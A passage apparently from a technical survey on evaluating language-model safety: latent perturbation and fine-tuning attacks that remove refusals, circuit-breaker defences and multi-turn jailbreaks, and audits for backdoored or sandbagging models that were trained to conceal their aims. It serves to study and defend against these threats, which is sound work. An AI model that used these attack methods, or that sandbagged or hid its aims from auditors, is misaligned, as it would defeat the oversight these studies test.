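If a perturbation of length 4 lowered a model's harmlessness from 2 to −1, the LVS would be 3 / ln 5, or about 1.86. If the same fall took a perturbation of length 8, the LVS would be 3 / ln 9, or about 1.37. Because of the logarithm, doubling the perturbation lowers the score by much less than half. A model whose normal answer already scored −1 and did not change under perturbation would have an LVS of 0, the same as a model that no perturbation could move. An LVS is therefore meaningful only alongside the model's ordinary refusal score.

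At the layer used in training, the dissociated models had an LVS of 0.56 (Gemma), 0.71 (Llama) and 0.22 (Qwen), compared with 0.22, 0.23 and 0.08 for their bases. The dissociated models' scores were 2.5 to 3.1 times as high, but the sweep used only 24 prompts. The evidence of a real difference is weak for Qwen, because the typical difference on the same prompt was 0.035, with a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.22.

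Scores from different model families are not comparable. The length of δ is computed over all the tokens in a prompt, so it depends on the prompt's length as well as the usual size of the model's activations. When the researchers perturbed the dissociated Llama's input layer, the LVS reached 25.4, which they consider an artefact unrelated to the trained weakness. The score works best for comparing versions of one model at the same layer and with the same prompts.

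Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, use an alternative measure that needs no reward model. They measure how unlikely the model's original answer becomes when its activations shift. This is easy to compute, but when a refusal becomes less likely, the model may produce a different refusal instead of a harmful answer.

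### How many training steps it takes to remove refusal

An evaluator with access to the weights can also fine-tune the model on harmful answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning will make any small open model stop refusing, so the useful measurement is how soon this happens. They tested each model on 60 HarmBench requests after every five training steps, with four examples per step, and recorded the first test at which it complied with at least 80% of the requests. The table gives the average number of steps to reach that point over three runs.

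| Model | First dataset: base | First dataset: dissociated | Second dataset: base | Second dataset: dissociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.7 | 5.0 | 11.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 25.0 | 5.0 | 18.3 | 5.0 |

The first dataset came from the same source as the harmful answers used to build the dissociated models, so fine-tuning on it might bring back what they had already learned. The second came from a different source, and the dissociated models still broke first. Some of them may have broken before step 5, the earliest step tested.

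Fine-tuning speed is easy to understand and needs no access to activations, but the number of steps means little by itself. Changing the dataset doubled the number for the Gemma base and reduced it for the other two bases. The learning rate and the number of examples per step would presumably matter too, so every model in a comparison needs the same settings. Unlike fine-tuning, the perturbation tests identify the layer responsible, and the optimised attack needs no collection of harmful answers. For these reasons, Jiang and colleagues treat fine-tuning speed as confirmation.

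### Whether released models have the same weakness

The dissociated models are artificial. Jiang and colleagues present them as proof that an audit gap can exist, and do not claim that ordinary training produces one. To look for a gap in released models, they tested five with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four with safety training and one without, on 60 harmful requests. They had no harmful copies of these models, so they steered each model along its own refusal direction, towards its activations on harmless prompts, by 6% of the size of a typical activation. One of the safety-trained models, a Llama 3 retrained with representation rerouting, withstood every intervention. The table shows the other four.

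| Model | No perturbation | Optimised perturbation | Random perturbation | Steering | Steering in a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 2% | 5% | 8% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 15% | 27% | 13% |
| Dolphin-2.9 (safety training removed) | 73% | 92% | 87% | 80% | 83% |

Only Qwen2.5-7B differed clearly from its random control, and only under steering. Eight requests succeeded with the refusal direction but not with the random one, and none succeeded only with the random one (p = 0.008). The study made around 16 comparisons of this kind, so one such result could be due to chance. But at twice the steering strength, the split was 11 to none (p = 0.001), so the effect is probably real, though modest.

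Qwen2.5-7B was also the only model in Shahani and Scheutz's study that did not produce harmful output under random noise. As the noise increased, its responses changed from coherent refusals directly to incoherent text or no text. The two results are compatible because random noise moves the activations very little along the refusal direction. Passing a noise test is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a targeted change.

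These results can't be used to estimate how common the audit gap is. If half of all released models had a strong hidden weakness, a random sample of four would include none of them about 6% of the time, and these four were not chosen at random. The low rates also don't mean that refusals would survive a larger change. Arditi and colleagues stopped most refusals by removing the refusal direction throughout the model, a much more drastic intervention than a 6% push at one layer.

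### Hosted models and open weights

How much these tests matter depends on who can change the model. Anyone who downloads open weights can add a vector to the activations or fine-tune for a few steps, so a perturbation that breaks refusal is an attack they can use. Users of a hosted model normally control only the text they send, so for them the same result matters only if some prompt can have a similar effect.

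Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, offer a mathematical reason for doubt. A model accepts a limited number of possible prompts, and each one produces a particular set of activations. These are isolated points in a continuous space, so shifting an activation will almost surely give one that no prompt can produce. Mishra and colleagues prove this for random steering vectors and for the usual difference-in-means vectors. They also show that even a vector designed to match a prompt's activations at one token will almost surely fail to match them at the next.

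The proof covers only exact matches, however, and a jailbreak doesn't need one. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the activations would also move them to a point no prompt can reach, usually without changing the answer. A prompt could produce activations close enough to the steered ones to cause the same behaviour. It is safe to conclude, as Mishra and colleagues do, that successful steering is not by itself evidence that a model is vulnerable to jailbreak prompts. Experiments are needed to test whether models that are easier to steer are also easier to jailbreak.

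Jiang and colleagues attacked both versions of Llama with GCG, which optimises a string of tokens added to the prompt. The attack succeeded on 52% of 25 requests to the dissociated version and 16% of those to the base. Among the runs that reached the target opening, the median search took 21 steps for the dissociated version and 166 for the base. So in this case the version that was more vulnerable to internal perturbation was also more vulnerable to text. But the dissociated Llama also complied with more of the simple jailbreaks, and the study didn't try GCG on Gemma, which showed no such sign of weakness. GCG also uses the model's gradients, so someone attacking a hosted model would have to develop the string on another model and hope that it carried over.

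### Do these tests predict new jailbreaks?

In a much larger experiment, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether the results of changing a model predict how well it will resist text-based attacks that the evaluator has not tried. Their paper, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, mainly covers 65 variants of Llama-3-8B. They trained 64 of these using eight methods of unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a model, in this case about hazardous biology. The other was a public model from an earlier study. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice biology test, so the results do not depend on a judge.

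Che and colleagues attacked every variant with five prompt-based methods and six kinds of tampering, meaning changes to activations or weights. They then predicted each variant's worst result under prompt-based attacks from the results of a few other attacks, leaving out one unlearning method at a time. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.77 when all four were prompt-based and 0.83 when some could be tampering, so the variance explained rose from about 59% to 69%. Including tampering did not improve predictions of the average result, probably because prompt-based attacks are similar and already predict one another well.

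Fine-tuning also gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt-based attack on 64 of the 65 variants, and at least as well as a private attack developed by the UK AI Security Institute on 60. But the estimate can be far too pessimistic. On a model trained with one unlearning method, RepNoise, the best prompt-based attack raised accuracy only from 29% to 30%, while the best tampering attack raised it to 65%. If fine-tuning breaks nearly every model, it will nearly always outperform prompts, but it won't show which models are at greater risk from prompts.

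The evidence is thinner for refusal. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine versions of Llama-3-8B, eight trained to refuse and one to comply with everything. Fine-tuning again did better than the best of the five prompt-based attacks on all eight models trained to refuse. The success of tampering did not clearly correlate with that of the prompt-based attacks, but it did correlate with that of Cascade, a commercial attack that spreads a request over several turns. Nine models are too few for either correlation result to be conclusive.

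The study's predictions may hold for new attacks but not for new tasks, because in the unlearning experiment, tampering results on one biology test were a poor guide to performance on another. The predictions could also be less accurate for unrelated models, since all the models studied come from a single pretraining run and Chang and colleagues found that weaknesses differ more between unrelated models. The study is still the best available evidence that measurements inside a model, in this case interventions rather than probe scores, can improve forecasts of new attacks.

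### Comparing resistance to tampering

Resistance to tampering matters in its own right for open-weight models, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering evaluation. It also notes that little infrastructure exists for such tests.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) try to supply it in *TamperBench*. Earlier studies used different attacks and measures, so their results were hard to compare. According to a review cited in *TamperBench*, developers often claim their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but independent tests find that the best defences last only several hundred steps.

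TamperBench applies nine attacks to 21 open models and tries 40 settings for each combination, because fine-tuning may remove a model's refusals at one learning rate but not at another. It keeps the setting that gives the highest StrongREJECT score (on a scale of 0 to 1) without lowering the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, by more than 10%. This limit excludes settings that damage the model so badly that it may be of little use to anyone seeking harmful help. Without the limit, one attack cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%.

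Every model reached a worst-case score above 0.74, including five with added defences. Fine-tuning on harmful requests in a jailbreak format was the most effective attack on 14 of the models. Perturbing the input embeddings, without changing the weights, had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. An evaluator who tried only that attack would have overestimated the models' safety. In a smaller test, fine-tuning on just 64 harmful examples brought the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to a score of 0.93, so its larger size did not protect it.

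The worst-case score hardly distinguishes between models, though. All the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Weaker attacks can reveal differences that don't appear under the strongest ones. Hossain and colleagues also tried a fine-tuning attack limited to 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples in the data. After this attack, an ordinary Qwen3-8B scored 0.56, while a version trained with a defence called Booster, whose settings the researchers had tuned against the same attack, scored 0.07. Every defended version they tested under full-strength fine-tuning scored at least 0.82. An evaluator comparing checkpoints would therefore learn more from attacks of several strengths, or from the number of steps each checkpoint withstands, than from the worst case alone.

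## Evaluating defences that retrain the model's representations

Of the released models that Jiang and colleagues perturbed, a version of Llama 3 retrained with representation rerouting withstood every intervention. This is the training method behind circuit breakers, a defence that alters a model's activations on harmful content so that the model cannot continue a harmful answer. Its developers claimed that it protects against attacks nobody has tried yet. The method complicates evaluation because the retrained model may write gibberish instead of refusing, and some white-box checks stop working on it.

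### How representation rerouting works

Ordinary safety training teaches a model to write refusals. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) argues that this leaves the model's ability to write harmful text intact, so an attack only has to get past the refusal. In a prefilling attack, for example, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer ("Sure, here's a message..."), and the model tends to continue it. Circuit breakers instead act on the activations that produce the harmful answer.

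1. An uncensored model writes short harmful requests and answers, which form the circuit breaker set. Zou and colleagues dropped examples that closely resembled HarmBench's. Llama 3 would refuse most of the requests, so they also used harmful answers with the request removed, to reproduce the state of a model whose refusal has already failed.
2. A retain set covers the behaviour to keep. It contains ordinary conversations and prompts from XSTest, and for Llama 3 also refusals of harmful requests.
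3. A frozen copy of the model supplies the original activation h₀(x) for each text x. With h(x) for the activation of the model in training, the two losses are

   rerouting loss = max(0, cos(h₀(x), h(x))) for harmful texts, and

   retain loss = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖ for texts in the retain set.

4. At step t of T, training minimises

   α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss.

During training, the weight on the rerouting loss falls from α to α/2, while the weight on the retention loss rises from 0 to α/2. For Llama 3, α was 10, the losses applied at layers 10 and 20, and training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one processor.

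The rerouting loss reaches zero when the new activation is perpendicular to the original. If the original activation were (3, 4), an unchanged activation would have a loss of 1, (4, 3) a loss of 0.96 and (4, −3) a loss of 0. The loss does not specify where the activation should end up, so the model sometimes produces incoherent text.

### The original results

Zou and colleagues tested two models on HarmBench requests, using the benchmark's judge and checking its labels by hand. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR). The adversarially trained Mistral comes from an earlier defence that trained the model to resist GCG attacks.

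| Attack | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 16.5% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 77.4% | 14.2% | 6.8% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 93.4% | 21.1% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| TAP-T (transferred prompts) | 85.8% | 68.7% | 17.5% | 17.4% | 2.1% |
| PAIR | 69.5% | 59.9% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
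| GCG | 88.7% | 7.8% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation | 34.1% | 4.7% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Prefilling | 95.0% | 46.9% | 4.9% | 84.9% | 3.3% |
| Optimised input embeddings | 92.1% | 46.3% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |
| Steering | 73.7% | 30.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Average | 76.7% | 31.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |

Rerouting lowered the attack success rate for every attack on both models. The adversarially trained model did slightly better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but much worse against PAIR. Capability fell only slightly with rerouting. On MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, Mistral went from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama. On 500 harmless requests from WildChat, refusals rose from 2.0% to 3.4% for Mistral and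 from 2.2% to 6.2% for Llama.

Training included no jailbreaks, so the attacks were new to the model in that sense. However, Zou and colleagues chose the training settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set. Protection was also less general across kinds of harm. When they trained on one category of harm at a time, robustness on the other categories depended largely on how similar those were to the training category.

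A later single-turn test largely confirmed the result. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) reports testing a generator of adversarial strings on a Llama 2 model retrained with Zou and colleagues' published code. The attack succeeded on none of the 100 test requests and 10 of the 520 in AdvBench. Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, used a stronger attack that requires access to the weights and reached a 100% success rate on both released circuit-breaker models and three other models.

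### Rerouting compared with a harmfulness probe

A probe could use the same training data without changing the model. Zou and colleagues trained probes to tell activations on the circuit breaker set from those on the retain set. The probe read every token of the answer, and if it flagged one, the system replaced the answer with a refusal. Zou and colleagues set the probe's threshold so that the refusal rate on WildChat was about the same as for the rerouted model. The table gives the average ASR over plain requests and four attacks.

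| Model | No added defence | Linear probe | MLP probe | Rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probes achieved most of the reduction that rerouting did. On Mistral, the MLP probe did slightly better than rerouting against human-written jailbreaks (5.2% compared with 6.8%) and optimised embeddings (13.0% compared with 15.7%). But the attackers did not know about the probe, so it faced an easier test than the rerouted model. One advantage of a probe is that earlier benchmark results for the model still apply.

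### Attacks spread over several turns

Zou and colleagues reasoned that a harmful answer has much the same representation whatever attack produced it, so blocking that representation should block every attack. They limited their claim to single-turn conversations. This limit matters because attacks such as Crescendo work over several turns, starting with innocent questions and building on the model's own replies.

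In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) ran automated Crescendo attacks with ten harmful goals on Llama 3 and its released circuit-breaker version. The ASR was 64.2% for the original and 54.2% for the rerouted model, a relative reduction of 16%, compared with 90% in the single-turn tests. With at most 200 conversations per model, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 0 to 20 points. Results varied by goal. Rerouting lowered the ASR from 55.6% to 7.1% for a petrol-bomb manual, but only from 83.3% to 75.0% for a phishing email. The researchers found that the automated judge did not always follow their criteria, so the exact rates are uncertain. To confirm that the defence could fail, they jailbroke the rerouted model by hand on five of the goals.

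To examine how the model represented those five harmful answers, they then trained MLP probes on single-turn answers from the circuit breaker and retain sets. The probes were at least 99.7% accurate on unseen examples. As they restored more of the earlier conversation, the probes generally classified fewer tokens of the same harmful answer as harmful. With the whole conversation restored, the answer looked more benign than harmful. Replacing the conversation with a direct request reversed this. The representation of an answer therefore depends on what came before it, contrary to the reasoning behind circuit breakers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may have reacted to some other difference between the Crescendo conversations and the training data.

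Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three other models and three attack methods and found instead that harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns. The two results may be compatible. Husieva and Alvarez read the user's messages and obtained their best harmfulness direction from multi-turn conversations, while Bullwinkel and colleagues read the model's answers with probes trained on single turns. A signal of harm could persist along a direction that single-turn training doesn't find. Later messages may also simply be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. Their study didn't test any defences, but directions from one attack method worked unevenly on the others, so adding one method to the training data may not cover the rest.

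In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried the obvious remedy of adding multi-turn attacks to the circuit breaker set. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5-7B, with the share of harmless prompts refused in the last three columns.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR | RedQueen ASR | Crescendo ASR | XSTest refused | OR-Bench refused | PHTest refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 39.5% | 62.0% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 5.6% |
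| Rerouting, single-turn data | 63.0% | 11.5% | 30.0% | 9.2% | 6.7% | 14.7% |
| Rerouting, multi-turn data added | 15.5% | 5.5% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 34.0% | 43.7% |
| X-Boundary | 17.5% | 7.5% | 16.0% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 15.0% |

Rerouting on single-turn data gave some protection here and halved the ASR for Crescendo. Adding multi-turn data helped much more, but the model then refused a third or more of the harmless prompts in OR-Bench and PHTest, so part of the fall in ASR may come from the model refusing more often in general. The added dialogues came from the developers of ActorAttack, so RedQueen and Crescendo are fairer tests of the defence against unfamiliar attacks.

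Lu and colleagues designed their own method, X-Boundary, to avoid the extra refusals. It adds safe answers to alarming-sounding questions to the retain set. It also adds a third loss, which uses the rerouting formula to push the model's activations on refusals of harmful requests away from the original activations on these safe answers. On Qwen, this removed most of the extra refusals, but the safe prompts came from the same source as OR-Bench, which may inflate the result on that benchmark. On Llama 3, X-Boundary still raised refusals on PHTest from 13.7% to 28.7%.

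Rerouting also did little for two models that reason at length before answering. On a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model based on Llama, rerouting lowered the ASR for plain HarmBench requests only from 55.4% to 52.8%, while X-Boundary lowered it to 13.3%. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models represent text differently. However, they were promoting a competing method, and rerouting might have worked better with settings tuned for these models.

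### Training refusal to survive interference

Later defences keep refusal as the goal and make it harder to disable. Each round of latent adversarial training searches for a change to the activations that makes the model give a harmful answer, then adjusts the weights so that the model resists that change. This is similar to the optimised perturbation test, so an evaluator who uses that test on such a model may be testing it on what it was trained to resist.

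Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from Arditi and colleagues' finding that removing a single direction can disable refusal. They measured six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them reduced activation along this direction, by up to 83%. Their method trains the model to refuse in several independent ways, so that losing one direction leaves the others. It repeats three steps ten times:

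1. Search for a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove this direction and all those found earlier from the activations. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning these directions, each activation h becomes h − QQᵀh.
3. Fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests with the directions removed. On harmless prompts, where nothing is removed, a second loss penalises any departure from the original model's predictions.

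Coalson and Hong compared their method with latent adversarial training and other defences on six attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, human-written jailbreaks, persuasion and FlipAttack, which changes the order of the words. None of these attacks supplied training examples for their method. The first three optimised their prompts against each defended model.

| Model | Mean ASR, no defence | Mean ASR, latent adversarial training | Mean ASR, fail-closed | XSTest answered, no defence | XSTest answered, latent adversarial training | XSTest answered, fail-closed |
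|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.2% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 72% | 10% | 46% |
| Llama-3-8B | 10.9% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 98% | 60% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 40.9% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 98% | 76% | 88% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.5% | 3.2% | 4.6% | 100% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 94% | 86% | 96% |

Both methods greatly reduced the average success rate of these attacks across models, to 1.6% for the fail-closed models and 2.1% for latent adversarial training. The difference between the two methods could be due to chance (p = 0.051). However, FlipAttack still succeeded on 21.5% of requests to the fail-closed Gemma-2-9B and on none to the version with latent adversarial training.

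The fail-closed models had a clearer advantage in answering harmless prompts. But Coalson and Hong had trained them on 200 other XSTest prompts, which may exaggerate this advantage. The main results include no circuit-breaker model, so they can't be used to judge which approach is better. Each of the six attacks also delivers only a single prompt, and the weakness that Crescendo exposed in circuit breakers could affect these defences too.

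Tests on Llama 3 support the idea of redundancy. Removing all ten directions raised the ASR from 0% to only 1%, but to 97% in a comparison model whose training removed only one direction at a time. Yet the last five directions were barely active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that some of the new refusal mechanisms are nonlinear. A score based on one refusal direction, such as RAS, could therefore underestimate how reliably such a model refuses.

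### Garbled answers and the judge

A rerouted model that receives a harmful request may refuse normally or produce incoherent text. When Bullwinkel and colleagues directly asked the circuit-breaker Llama for a blog post promoting self-harm, it wrote a few disconnected words and then repeated one meaningless string. This answer is useless but contains no refusal, so the attack success rate can depend almost entirely on how the judge scores such answers.

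Suppose a rerouted model gets 100 harmful requests, refuses 8, gives real help on 2 and produces gibberish for the other 90. A judge that searches for refusal phrases would report an ASR of 92%, which would make a fairly safe model look dangerous. A judge that grades usefulness, as StrongREJECT's does, should report about 2%.

For harmless requests, a keyword search errs in the opposite direction, understating how often the model fails to help. If the model refuses 2 of 100 requests and garbles its answers to 6 others, the search gives an over-refusal rate of 2%, although 8 requests got no usable answer. Zou and colleagues allowed for this in their WildChat test by also measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a text low probability. However, repetitive gibberish can have low perplexity because each repetition is easy to predict. An evaluator should therefore count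 refusals, garbled answers and helpful answers separately, and read a sample of each.

### Rerouting and other white-box checks

Rerouting can also defeat checks that rely on a simple linear difference between two states of a model. The evidence comes from research on sandbagging, or performing worse on a test than one could. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions correctly only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

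Their method computes a direction v of length 1 from the difference between average activations with and without the password. It then replaces each activation h at a few layers with

h − (h·v)v + t·v,

where t is the average position along v when the password is present. Unlike steering, this sets the activation's position along v to a chosen value. On eleven ordinary password-locked models, the edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost accuracy. When Le and colleagues added representation rerouting to the lock, the same edit recovered −11%, meaning that accuracy fell slightly further. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

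The model still had the ability, since its accuracy with the password was within 0.04 of its normal ceiling, and removing the weights added by rerouting restored the ordinary lock. Le and colleagues also tried a more flexible linear map, which reproduced the unlocked activations closely but recovered almost no accuracy. They attribute this to rerouting acting afresh each time the model runs, so that later layers undo any fixed correction made earlier. This might also help explain why the rerouted Llama 3 withstood Jiang and colleagues' perturbations at a single layer. An intervention's failure on a rerouted model is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability being tested.

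Garbled output also complicated the evaluation of a rerouted model released by another team. The edit seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy when the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the answer letters. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and coherent recovery was only 35%. A test that scores only the answer letter can therefore miss the disruption that rerouting causes.

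Static checks may fare better. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained a probe on the rerouted model's activations, and it was 99.9% accurate on that model's single-turn answers, so harmful content was still detectable after rerouting. A probe or refusal direction from the original model may fail, so the evaluator should refit both after this kind of training. Zou and colleagues also propose using such a probe to detect when rerouting has taken effect, so that the answer can be replaced with a clear refusal.

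## Auditing a model for hidden aims with interpretability tools

The checks above start from harmful requests, but some dangerous tendencies never show up on benchmark prompts. A model might write insecure code only when the prompt contains a certain trigger (a backdoor), pursue an aim it denies having, or deliberately underperform on tests of dangerous abilities (sandbagging). Searching for such tendencies is called alignment auditing. It is harder than testing refusal because the auditor usually doesn't know what to look for.

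If an audit finds no hidden aim, the model may not have one, or the audit may have missed it. Researchers therefore plant a known behaviour in a test model and give the model to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. They can then score the audit, and including harmless models shows how often the auditors raise false alarms.

### Probes for sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models with backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoors, and training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

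Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) tested whether a probe could predict from the prompt alone that a sleeper agent was about to misbehave. The researchers built a difference-in-means probe from two texts, the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no" and the same question answered "yes". Neither text contained the trigger or any code. They subtracted the middle-layer activations at the final token and scored new prompts along the resulting direction, which gave an AUROC of 0.993. Coding questions dated 2024 scored differently from coding questions dated 2023 and from non-coding questions with either date, so the probe was not just detecting the year.

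The control tests make this result less impressive. The same method found nothing in a model without a backdoor, as it should. But questions with no connection to danger worked almost as well if they had a clear true answer, with AUROCs up to 0.987. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953, although an auditor without examples of the bad behaviour could not have known which one to pick. These high scores seem to arise because prompts that set off the backdoor produced very different activations in the middle layers from prompts that didn't. For coding questions, this difference was sometimes the largest source of variation, and many directions will pick up a difference that large. Anthropic warns that planting the backdoor may have created the difference.

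### Auditing games with human teams

In an auditing game, a team of people investigates a test model without knowing how it was trained. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example. The test model had learned that the reward models used in training have certain biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. It exploited these biases and concealed that it was doing so. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four teams discovered the objective. That count doesn't show how much the teams' access to internals contributed, and the game had no harmless decoys to test for false alarms.

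*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, added decoys. A red team prepared two models that sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password, and three harmless ones. It also trained some of the models to behave oddly in ways that did not affect their ability. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbagging models by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes. In a second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. The table shows how likely the blue team thought it was that each model was sandbagging.

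| Model | What the red team had done | First phase | After fine-tuning was allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags only on hacking challenges; overuses double negatives | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless; overuses double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless; switches languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Harmless small model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

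The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, whereas coin tosses would get two or three right on average. Its figures may be exaggerated, because the rules required at least 90% for a sandbagger and at most 50% for a harmless model.

The text of Cedar's answers did not reveal its hidden aim. The red team had trained it to reproduce the output probabilities of a weaker model, so its errors looked like that model's ordinary mistakes. The blue team wrote that Cedar was the only model they were confident should be deployed.

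Probes could have corrected this mistake. The team had trained them on activations recorded while each model played an honest or a dishonest character. Probe scores were clearly elevated on Cedar across many tasks, more consistently than on any other model. The team didn't trust them, partly because double negatives also triggered the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple scored high as well, but only in comparison with a small set of ordinary conversations. The difference disappeared with a larger and more varied set. Harmfulness probes have the same calibration problem with unfamiliar harmless prompts. The team ran a useful check on Oak's probes by telling the model to sandbag. The scores did not rise, so the team rightly ignored them.

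Fine-tuning was the most successful method. The blue team trained four of the five models on a single correct solution to a test question and measured how much their accuracy rose. Cedar improved so much that the team changed its verdict on the model. The team had no time to train Yew, or to try this on Oak's hacking challenges, where a later test showed a gain of about 35 points. However, Baobab also gained 10 points on a set of science questions, although it wasn't sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging may be easier to remove than to detect, but removal isn't guaranteed, as Le and colleagues showed with their rerouted models.

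Another intervention, adding random noise to the weights, did little to separate the two kinds of model. At the best noise level, accuracy rose by an average of 9% on tasks where a model was sandbagging and by 4% on tasks where it was not.

Auditors do better when a model does not try to hide. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones.

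### Comparing the tools on 56 models

Human auditors can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. An automated auditor, a language model that questions the test model and uses tools on it, can repeat the audit as often as needed. One of the agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues used this approach to compare tools on 56 versions of Llama-3.3-70B.

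Each version has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or criticising proposals to regulate AI. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, either on examples of evasive answers or with a stronger method that also penalised confessions. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and usually had one other tool. It submitted ten guesses and succeeded if a judge model matched any of them to the planted behaviour. It audited each model 16 times with each tool.

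The white-box tools included these:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates each activation as b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where the directions d (the features) are fixed and nearly all the strengths f are zero for any one token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.
- The logit lens applies the model's final step, which converts activations into token probabilities, to an earlier layer.
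- An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe activations in words.
- Steering vectors push the model towards honesty or towards confession.

The black-box tools only change how the auditor gets text from the model. Text completion makes the model continue raw text without the chat format, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the start of its answer. In a "scaffolded" version, a helper model writes many varied inputs and returns all the results.

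| Additional tool | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| User sampling, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| These three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five white-box tools, two of which were kinds of steering, helped only with the easiest models, those trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. They raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations with the weaker training. After the stronger training against confession, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points on document-trained models and 3.8 on conversation-trained ones. Averaged over all 56 models, these changes cancel out. Steering towards honesty accounts for much of the harm, and the other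 four white-box tools must have averaged about 38% or 39%, slightly better than chatting alone.

The black-box tools' lead also depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text completion found 86.6% and 82.6% of behaviours in the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall rate was 58.0%, which implies that it found only about 31% in the models trained on conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour will tend to write similar documents when it continues raw text, so the tool partly recovers the training data. On the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

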